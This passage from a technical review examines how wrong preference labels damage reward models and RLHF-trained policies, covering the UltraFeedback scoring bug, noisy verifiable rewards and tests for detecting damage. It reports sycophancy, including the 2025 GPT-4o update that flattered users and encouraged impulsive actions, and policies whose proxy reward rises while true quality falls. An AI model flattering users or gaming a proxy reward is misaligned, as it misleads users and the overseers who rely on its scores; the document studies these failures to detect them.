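To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all the responses with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. With best-of-N selection, answers became more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew,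 and less sycophantic on the others.

This shows that reward models often favor agreement, but not that wrong labels are the cause. The reward models may have failed to distinguish true answers from false ones. Responses from a model told to agree may also differ from corrections in other ways, such as how confident they sound.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF judged responses within their own conversations. One could test the conjecture by having someone other than the prompt's writer label each conversation and checking whether the bias shrinks.

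### A scoring bug in UltraFeedback

Software can also produce clustered errors. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 critiqued each response and gave it an overall score, which developers used to decide which response counted as chosen. In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data curation tools, looked through the chosen responses with the highest scores and found that many were poor. GPT-4 had criticized these responses harshly, yet they had a score of 10, the highest possible.

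Argilla found hundreds of such examples, reported the bug, and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. The errors were far from random. They gave bad responses the highest possible score, so those responses would nearly always count as chosen or at least tie for first place. A flaw like this can teach a reward model that some kinds of bad response are good, even if it affects only a small part of the dataset.

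While the original data awaited repair, Argilla stopped using the overall scores and instead chose responses by their average rating on several separate qualities. This new rule changed about 50% of the chosen responses. Wu attributes that change to the corrected ratings, but the bug did not cause most of it. Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new labels, and it beat Zephyr, a similar model that had used the old scores, on a public benchmark. Because the new rule changed far more labels than the bug had affected, this comparison doesn't show how much harm the bug did.

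Two sensible ways of summarizing GPT-4's opinions disagreed on the best response about half the time, though each prompt had more than two responses to choose from. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) raises a related concern about a widely used version of UltraFeedback that reduces ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following to one chosen response. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, choosing one response means favoring one of them. For a developer with different priorities, the resulting "errors" would be concentrated on those prompts.

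### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody had swapped any labels, but ratings that accurately record what users liked can still favor agreeable answers over good ones.

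OpenAI's early assessment is that the combined changes in the update weakened the influence of another reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

Before release, offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests had the same problem as the 5% example. They relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward signal, so a bias toward agreeable answers would have raised both the rewards and the test results.

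Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive results from users over the testers' unease. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

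## What a damaged reward model does to the trained policy

The ED50 describes a reward model's scores, but users see only the responses from a policy selected or trained with those scores. Halving the margin doesn't necessarily make those responses worse. The effect depends on how the developer uses the scores and whether the swaps also changed their order.

### Why a smaller margin can be harmless

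Like pairwise accuracy, best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change which response the system keeps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its margins are.

Policy training does use the size of the margins, but a developer can often compensate for a change in size. The usual aim is to maximize

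average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Nishimori and colleagues use the known solution to this problem. The optimal policy writes response y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y and r(y) is its reward. Since the reward appears only as r/β, halving every reward has exactly the same effect as doubling β.

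Suppose the starting model writes responses A and B equally often, A's reward is 2 points higher, and β is 1. The optimal policy writes A 88% of the time. If swapped labels halve the difference to 1 point, A's share falls to 73%, but setting β to 0.5 brings it back to 88%. Developers usually choose β by experiment, so they could correct for uniformly smaller reward differences without knowing anything was wrong with the labels.

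Some training methods remove the scale of the rewards automatically. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use for most of their experiments. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

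Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Halving every reward halves both the numerator and the denominator of each advantage, so the advantages stay the same.

Rescaling restores the size of the margins but not the information in them. Suppose a reward model's scores for a group of responses differ by only a few hundredths of a point, and only because some responses are longer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those differences as much influence as the differences in a group where one response is excellent and the rest are poor.

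A single change to β can't fully undo swaps, because they shrink clear margins more than close ones. At a swap rate of one third, an ideal reward model's margin on a pair with 90% agreement shrinks by a factor of about four, so dividing β by four restores the margin's effect on the policy. But on a pair with 99% agreement, the policy would then favor the better response by about 15 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 under the original margin and a β of 1.

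The policy should still improve if the damaged reward model ranks all responses in the same order as the true reward. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for such a reward has a higher average true reward than the starting model, assuming that the responses differ in quality and that the starting model has some chance of writing each one. The result holds because the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that is larger for better responses, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

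The theorem doesn't determine the size of the improvement. In the example with A and B, a difference of 0.02 points instead of 2 would still satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the policy would write A 50.5% of the time instead of 88%.

### When the order changes or training is slow

These arguments depend on the order of the scores being preserved. Wu's measured preference flip rates suggest that it is only partly preserved, and no choice of β can correct a changed order.

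Even a perfect order doesn't make training fast. Razin and colleagues study the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward across the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independently sampled responses, y and y′:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

The variance is high when the reward model clearly separates the responses that this policy is likely to write, and low when it gives them similar scores. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

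(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound holds however accurate the reward model is, and it applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training. Its constant depends on the network, the maximum response length, β and the size of the desired increase. When the variance is low, the gradient that drives training is small. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The analysis assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

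Halving every margin would cut the variance of the raw scores to a quarter and raise this minimum time by about 59%. But Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying all rewards by a constant changes the variance without changing how well the model distinguishes responses. Halving every margin therefore has no effect on the rescaled variance. A reward model still has low variance after rescaling if its large score differences are mostly between responses that the policy rarely writes.

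A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow and some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same score. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above the rest and ranks the others wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

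To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, varying how many of the reward models' training pairs came from the policy's own responses. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They also compressed its scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
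|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. The advantage of high variance didn't always last, because the gold reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could later fall.

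After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The comparison covers only a few reward models, including one the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Swapped labels may not slow training in the same way. Swaps shrink large margins the most, so after rescaling, responses of similar quality could end up further apart than before, and a single policy may write mostly such responses. Razin and colleagues took their training labels from the gold model without adding errors, so their experiments can't settle the question. They do show that a developer can't infer how well a reward model will train a policy from its accuracy alone.

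### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Wu tested whether swapped labels lead to worse responses by using the reward models for best-of-N selection. A separate language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, starting with the first response alone, then choosing from 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses. The reward model trained without swaps was the gold model used to score the selected responses.

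With no labels swapped, selection raised the gold score by 0.335 points. If the scores fit the logistic curve, labelers would prefer the selected response to an average one about 58% of the time. With half the labels swapped, the gain was effectively zero, so the reward model's picks were no better than random ones. Wu plots the gain shrinking progressively between these two levels but gives no numbers for it.

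DeBERTa's preference flip rates allow a rough estimate of how much gain remains when the swapped model does the selection. If the scores of the swapped and unswapped models are jointly normal, their correlation is cos(π × flip rate), and selection with the swapped model should achieve that fraction of the full gain.

| Swap rate | Preference flip rate (Wu) | Estimated share of the best-of-N gain kept |
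|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 94% |
| 30% | 20.4% | 80% |
| 50% | 43.7% | 20% |

By this estimate, selection would lose only about a tenth of its benefit at 16.3% label noise, the level that halves DeBERTa's margin.

The estimate is probably too optimistic, since it predicts a gain of 20% at the highest swap rate, where Wu found almost none. One likely reason is that the 64 responses came from a single model and were closer in quality than typical test pairs. If the gain of 0.335 was for 64 responses, their gold scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.14. Close pairs change order most easily, so the true losses at swap rates of 10 to 30% may be larger than those in the table. Wu doesn't say which of the two reward models made the selections.

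The choice of grader makes the unswapped condition look better than it should. When the unswapped model both selects and grades, its mistakes count as successes. A model trained on the same unswapped labels with a different seed would disagree with it on some pairs and show a smaller gain. An independent grader would probably show a smaller difference between the unswapped and swapped models. The result at 50% is more reliable, because random selection has no expected gain under any grader.

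While the gold gain disappeared, every reward model's own score kept rising with N, even that of the model trained with half its labels swapped. This follows mathematically from selecting the highest score. The highest of 64 random numbers from a bell curve averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, even if the numbers are unrelated to quality. A rising proxy score in best-of-N shows only that the reward model gives different responses different scores.

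Best-of-N chooses among responses that the original policy could already write, while training changes the policy itself. Wu expects the same damage to the reward model to degrade a trained policy more than best-of-N, but did not test this.

### Win rates after training on noisy labels

Two studies trained policies on labels with increasing amounts of random error, and their results look very different. Both used DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the studies give only indirect evidence about damaged reward models.

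In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how often their 770-million-parameter policies beat the starting model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the policies still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50% they lost slightly more often than they won.

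Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's response was more helpful than a reference response.

| Labels flipped | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the HH-RLHF win rate by only 4.9 points, with no sharp drop at the end.

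The two teams counted noise differently, but correcting for this makes their results look even further apart. Gao and colleagues took their labels from a gold model, so their noise rate is the total error rate. Nishimori and colleagues flipped HH-RLHF labels that already contained errors. If a quarter of those labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% raised the total error rate to 45%, within the range where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses.

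The opponent in the comparison is a better explanation. Gao and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting model, so a policy that learned nothing would win about 50% of the time. It could win far more often against a fixed reference response if the starting model was already good. Suppose Llama won 75% of its HH-RLHF comparisons before DPO. Correct labels would then have added 9.5 points, and flipping 40% of them would have removed about half of that gain. Without the starting model's win rate, the small drop in the table can't show how much of DPO's benefit survived.

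Part of the bend in the earlier curve comes from using win rate as the measure. Suppose the policy's average advantage over the starting model is two standard deviations of the score difference, and noise ε reduces it in proportion to 1 − 2ε. The win rate would be about 98% without noise, 88% at 20%, 66% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The advantage shrinks steadily, but the win rate falls slowly at first because the policy wins nearly every comparison by a wide margin.

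This example loses about 16 points between 40 and 50% noise, a smaller drop than Gao and colleagues measured. The limited number of labels probably explains some of the difference, since matching clean labels on near-ties takes 25 times as many labels at 40% noise and 100 times as many at 45%. A policy can therefore seem to tolerate noise well until shortly before it stops learning, so the flat part of the curve isn't evidence that the noise there is harmless.

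### How well accuracy predicts the result

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the performance of the policy trained with it. To vary reward model quality, they trained ten models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

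For each combination, the researchers compared the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly:

share of gain achieved = gain with the proxy / gain with the gold model

A low share means high policy regret, the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The Spearman correlation between a proxy reward model's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, and the most accurate one often did not produce the best policy.

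Accuracy is useful, but with a correlation of 0.61 it accounts for only about 37% of the variation in how the PPO policies ranked. The 90 combinations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only ten reward models. Most of the gold models had learned from flipped labels, so the experiment measures how well one reward model can substitute for another more than how well either reflects human preferences.

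Wen and colleagues also found that the best pairs for measuring accuracy depend on the method. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the result best when the chosen responses were of middling quality and the rejected ones were poor. For PPO, the best pairs had chosen responses near the top and middling rejected ones. They attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, toward responses near the top of the range, which makes the reward model's errors there matter more. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which allows more movement than usual, and the correlation between accuracy and the result might be higher with one.

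A larger comparison found an even wider gap between the two methods. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark on which a reward model must, for most questions, pick the one good response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N performance was 0.87.

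Malik and colleagues then trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. These policies matched one that the same developers had trained by DPO, which averaged 60.3 on nine tests, up from 54.1 for the starting model. Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint across several training settings, which would hide a decline later in training.

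The plateau suggests that a reward model could lose some accuracy to wrong labels and still train an equally good policy. But the 17 reward models differed in base model, data and training settings, and none was trained on deliberately flipped labels. Wrong labels may do more harm than those differences did, especially if the errors favor a particular kind of response.

High benchmark scores also didn't guarantee good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from differently trained versions of a base model, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts than PPO used. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were among the least helpful. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

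Razin and colleagues offer a possible explanation for part of this mismatch. They prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly, so the best reward model depends on the policy. In their experiments, the public reward model that led to the highest gold reward varied between policies. One inaccurate model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the gold reward.

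### Noisy rewards for answers that a program can check

Developers also train language models on mathematics and code, where a program, rather than a reward model, can check the answer. The program compares the model's final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code on tests. The rewards can still be wrong if the stored answer is wrong or the program rejects a correct answer written in an unusual form. Three papers from 2026 seem to reach conflicting conclusions about how much these errors matter.

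In earlier studies, models trained on entirely wrong answers did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data from one of those studies and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, which were the model's own earlier mistakes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly replaced some stored answers with the model's own most common wrong answer.

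Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a different kind of error. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and sometimes swapped passes and failures in the test results for a whole group of responses. They redrew these reversals each time a problem came up.

| Source of errors | Effect compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|
| Test results reversed afresh (Plesner and colleagues) | Within 1 point at up to 20% errors, about 2 points lower at 30%, much lower from 40% |
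| Stored answers replaced (Rahman and colleagues) | Close at up to 30% in most settings. Qwen kept most of its gains in mathematics and science at up to 70%, but Llama did worse from 50% |
| Stored answers replaced (Zhu and Kang) | 1.5% lower accuracy at 10% errors, 8–10% lower at 100% |
| Human mistakes in database queries (Zhu and Kang) | 5–12% lower accuracy |

The three papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest, since all report fairly small losses when 10 to 30% of the rewards or answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang emphasize that every error rate they tested caused some loss, while Plesner and colleagues emphasize how small the losses are. These losses are also uncertain. In the programming experiment, which had only 90 test problems, the 95% confidence interval at 20% errors runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

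The harm also depends on what the model had already learned. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen, which had been trained on a lot of mathematical text, tolerated many wrong answers in mathematics, but its performance on graph problems, which are rarer in training data, fell once 50% of the answers were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whether the stored answers were right or wrong, which suggests it was memorizing them. Many of Llama's explanations also did not support the answers it gave.

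The database result is the most relevant to ordinary labeling because the errors were real. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a public dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 of the stored queries (62%) needed correction. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1% more accurate than models trained on the originals. That error rate is much higher than most estimates for preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much a more typical rate would reduce accuracy.

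### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Freshly drawn errors do limited harm because they tend to cancel. When Plesner and colleagues reversed a group's test results, each reward r became 1 − r, and each advantage A became −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The factor 1 − 2p also appears in the swap formula for preference labels. At an error rate of 20%, the average push on the policy is 60% as strong as with correct rewards and still goes in the right direction. The formula leaves out complications such as GRPO's limits on how far one update can move the policy.

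At the same error rate, errors that affect single responses can do more harm than errors that affect a whole group, because they change the order within the group instead of reversing all of it. At a 10% error rate, the best scores for Qwen3 8B were about 0.89 with whole-group errors and 0.85 to 0.86 with single-response errors, compared with 0.90 with correct rewards. Most of these settings had only two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

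A fixed reward model repeats its errors. If it scores the worse of two responses higher on 20% of prompts, the policy gets the same wrong signal every time one of those prompts comes up, and longer training makes it favor the worse response more consistently. If each scoring of a pair instead had an independent 20% chance of error, the policy would eventually learn to favor the better response on every prompt.

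Random label swaps can average out while the reward model is learning, but policy training can't remove any distortion that remains in the scores afterwards. Policy training may magnify the distortion, since it moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high.

Wrong stored answers also stay the same throughout training, yet Rahman and colleagues found that models tolerated a moderate number of them, probably because a wrong answer to one mathematics problem has little effect on how the model answers others. A reward model's errors can spread much further because it scores every response using the same learned features. If it overvalues agreement with the user, as the signals behind the GPT-4o update may have done, the error affects every conversation in which the user is wrong.

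Plesner and colleagues came closer to this situation when they replaced the program tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 0.871 on the real tests, not far below the 0.900 it reached with correct rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores for its responses kept rising. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judge's scores aren't strictly comparable with the real test scores because the judge scored training problems and the real tests were run on held-out ones.

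## Tests that reveal a damaged reward model

A reward model can be damaged even when its accuracy and calibration error look normal and the policy's reward is rising. The tests most sensitive to this damage require a second reward model trained on cleaner labels, which developers seldom have. Other revealing tests have fewer requirements, but their results are easier to explain by something other than damage.

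### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose a developer has one reward model trained on trusted labels and another trained on doubtful ones, and runs both on the same test pairs. Pairs on which the models prefer the same response can't show which model is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the pairs on which they differ. If the trusted model alone is right on b pairs and the doubtful model alone is right on c pairs, then

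z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

When the models are equally accurate, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

At a swap rate of 10%, DeBERTa's preference changed on 11.3% of the 8,552 test pairs, or about 966. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, a net loss of about 77 pairs. So about 521 pairs went from right to wrong (b) and about 445 from wrong to right (c), which gives a z of 77/√966, or 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 75 comparisons. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate test sets would give a z of only 1.25, because that calculation allows for one model having been tested on easier pairs, which can't happen when both are tested on the same pairs.

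With an expected z of 2.5, the test should find a significant difference about 70% of the time. Wu compared each of the five DeBERTa models trained without swaps with each of the five trained at 10% swaps, and 64% of these 25 comparisons showed a significant difference. At 20% swaps and above, every comparison did. At 30%, the net loss is about 385 of 1,745 changed pairs, which gives a z of 9.2.

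McNemar's test has two serious weaknesses. It can't detect margins that shrink without changing order, because no pair then counts toward b or c. It can also mislead when the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In the earlier example, 5% of pairs share a misleading feature and 80% of their labels are wrong. If a test set of 8,552 pairs had the same errors, the model that learned the wrong preference would win about 342 of the 428 affected pairs and lose 86, so the test would favor the damaged model with a z of about 12.

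### Two good models also disagree

A significant result shows that two particular models differ in accuracy, but not that their labels caused the difference, because random seeds also affect accuracy. Suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and that any two models trained on the same labels disagree on about 900 test pairs. McNemar's test would then find a significant difference in about one in five comparisons between equally good sets of labels, instead of one in 20.

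Seed effects can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, repeated the same training with only the seed changed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Two models pretrained with different seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. Wu's DeBERTa models probably did too, because they all started from the same pretrained network.

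This is why it matters that Wu didn't measure the flip rate between two unswapped models with different seeds. If that rate is about 3%, most of the 11.3% flip rate comes from the swaps, but if it is about 10%, most of it would have occurred without them. Wu also doesn't report how often McNemar's test finds a significant difference between two such models.

### Letting several models vote

Training several models on each set of labels can separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the seed. Wu adapted a test from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020). The test was designed for questions such as whether people's direct comparisons match those implied by their ratings, and the paper found that they differ. In Wu's version, five models trained without swaps and five trained with them each vote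 on every test pair.

If X of the k models in one group and Y of the k models in the other prefer the first response, the pair adds this amount to the test statistic T:

(X² − X + Y² − Y) / (2(k − 1)) − XY/k

With five models per group, a pair adds 2.5 to T when each group is unanimous but the two choose opposite responses, and nothing when all ten models agree. Some split votes add a small negative amount, so that T averages zero when both groups have the same voting probabilities. T uses no test labels, so errors in those labels can't affect it.

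The formula requires at least two models per group. Rastogi and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the preferences, no test can reliably distinguish the groups using one vote from each. With one model per group, a disagreement could come from the labels or from the seed, and there is no way to tell which from the votes.

To check whether T is larger than chance would produce, the test pools the ten votes on each pair, randomly splits them into two new groups of five, and recalculates T. Wu did this 10,000 times and found a significant difference at every swap rate (p < 0.01).

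That p-value may be too small, because shuffling each pair separately assumes that a model's votes on different pairs are independent. A model that happens to favor long answers will favor them on many pairs. Reassigning whole models between the groups avoids this problem. Ten models can form two groups of five in only 126 distinct ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, and Wu's result at 10% swaps could still be significant. With Gemma's three seeds per group, there are only ten ways, so p could never fall below 0.1.

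T also provides an estimate of the missing control. Rearranging the formula gives

T = (k/2) × number of test pairs × (disagreement between groups − average disagreement within groups)

For Wu's experiment, dividing T by 2.5 × 8,552 gives the difference in parentheses.

| Swap rate | T (Wu) | Extra disagreement between groups | DeBERTa's preference flip rate (Wu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3 | 0.5 points | 11.3% |
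| 20% | 327.3 | 1.5 points | – |
| 30% | 615.6 | 2.9 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 1,988.9 | 9.3 points | 43.7% |

At 10% swaps, the flip rate was 11.3%. If this rate measures disagreement between groups, two models from the same group disagreed on almost 11% of test pairs on average, so nearly all of the flip rate would be ordinary variation between training runs.

The figures are not fully consistent. At 50% swaps, the average disagreement within groups would be about 34%. If models trained without swaps disagree on about 10% of pairs, those trained with half their labels swapped would have to disagree with one another on about 59%, which is more than random guessing would produce. Wu may have calculated flip rates only between models with the same seed, or scaled T differently. Neither would change the conclusion at 10% swaps. Models with the same seed should agree more than others, so in the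 first case the true disagreement between seeds would be even higher. In the second, doubling T would still leave disagreement within groups above 10%.

### Finding a reference

Both tests require a reference, either a model known to be clean or several models trained for comparison, and Wu acknowledges that standard practice provides neither. A developer with enough trusted labels to train a good reference could use it as the reward model.

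An imperfect reference is still useful. For example, a developer could train one group of models on one supplier's labels and another group on the same number of labels from a second supplier. The numbers need to match because models trained on less data would differ for that reason alone. A significant T would show that the models learned different preferences from the two suppliers' labels, but not which supplier is right. If both suppliers' workers fall for the same confident falsehoods, the test will not detect that error.

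### What the margins can show

Plotting the distribution of margins on a test set requires only one reward model. In Wu's models trained without swapped labels, the distribution had a clear peak above zero and a long tail of large positive margins. As more labels were swapped, the distribution moved toward zero and became symmetric, and with 50% swapped it was centered on zero.

But a small margin alone can't identify wrong labels. An ideal reward model gives the same margin, 1.05, to a pair with 90% agreement and 20% of its labels swapped as to a harder pair with 74% agreement and no swaps.

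Training settings can shrink margins too. Wen and colleagues trained their reward models with a penalty on squared scores, which pulls every score toward zero. Margins also vary somewhat between models trained with identical settings. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under the same conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The variance of a pair's margin across the ten models averaged 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning, equivalent to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3 points.

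A very sensitive test of margins can therefore mislead. Wu's standardised effect size of 0.35 at 10% swaps gives a t-statistic of about 32 over 8,552 pairs, far beyond any usual threshold, but a harmless change of scale could produce a similar result.

Comparing two gaps within the same model avoids the problem of scale. The Ties section of the RewardBench 2 benchmark (Malik et al.) does this with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether the model rates every correct answer above every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

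Suppose a model scores two correct answers, "red" and "green", at 2.1 and 1.9, and a wrong answer, "brown", at 0.4. Both correct answers outscore the wrong one, and the gap between them is only 0.2, compared with at least 1.5 between either of them and "brown", so the model passes both parts of the test. If a damaged model scores the same answers 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, its accuracy is still perfect, but it arbitrarily prefers "red" to "green" by 0.5 while preferring "green" to "brown" by only 0.2. Halving every score would change neither model's result. The test can't distinguish wrong labels from other causes of poor scores, and it covers only questions with a clear set of right answers.

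### Accuracy by category

Dividing test pairs by subject or difficulty shows losses that an average hides, as in the experiment where random labels hurt reasoning much more than safety. In Malik and colleagues' results, even the model with the highest average scored only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u," compared with 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers. The precise-instruction category has only 160 prompts, so its score is uncertain by about seven points either way.

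Category scores can also help predict which uses of a reward model will suffer. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on other categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. After PPO training, accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with mathematics results. They suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO.

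A score below chance is strong evidence of reversed labels, because random errors push accuracy toward chance but not past it. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped preferences as controls. Three of them scored 42.0%, 21.9% and 6.1% on a benchmark where guessing gets about 25%. Policies trained with the first two averaged 56.4 and 54.2 on other tests, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy. The third model evidently rated wrong answers above correct ones, and the policy trained with it averaged only 38.0.

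### Expert labels and more responses per prompt

A few hundred expert labels would measure a small drop in accuracy from random damage less precisely than the existing HH-RLHF test set does, even if a quarter of that set's labels are wrong at random. At that error rate, one perfect label is as informative as about four ordinary ones, so the set's 8,552 pairs would be equivalent to about 2,100 perfect labels.

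Expert labels are more useful for finding errors that the training and test labels share. In the 5% example, the model with the wrong preference scores 99% on the original labels but 95% on correct ones. A random sample of 400 pairs would contain only about 20 affected pairs, so choosing pairs that have the suspected feature works better. The model would get nearly all of 100 such pairs wrong.

With two models, experts need to judge only the pairs on which the models disagree. With 10% of labels swapped, about 54% of the pairs on which Wu's models disagreed went from right to wrong, according to the test labels. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the true figure is about 58%. Roughly 300 expert judgments would detect that imbalance with 80% probability, but many more could be needed if most of these pairs are near-ties on which experts also disagree.

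A reliable test set can require a lot of checking. Malik and colleagues examined every mathematics and safety example by hand and used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o judge the four answers and then asked Claude to identify the most accurate one. They discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed.

Ranking several responses to each prompt also makes a test set slightly more informative. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on five responses per prompt instead of two, its correlation with best-of-N results rose from 0.635 to 0.656, and with PPO results from 0.642 to 0.671. These gains are smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about 0.04 for two responses. Calibration error on the five responses was a very poor predictor, with correlations of 0.173 for best-of-N and 0.063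 for PPO.

Because ranking five responses takes more work than ranking two, Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of comparisons their simulated, fallible annotators could make. Extra responses still helped predict best-of-N results, though the benefit faded quickly when few comparisons were allowed. For PPO, the extra responses gave no significant advantage.

### Adding more wrong labels on purpose

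Another way to examine a dataset is to swap increasing shares of its labels and retrain the reward model at each swap rate. This needs several training runs but no trusted labels. Shen and colleagues suggested that HH-RLHF had noisier labels than other datasets because its reward model lost confidence early as more labels were swapped. LMSYS Arena showed the same pattern.

The swap formula supports this reading but also shows that a low ED50 is the wrong sign to look for. Take an ideal model and a pair on which 98% of careful labelers would agree.

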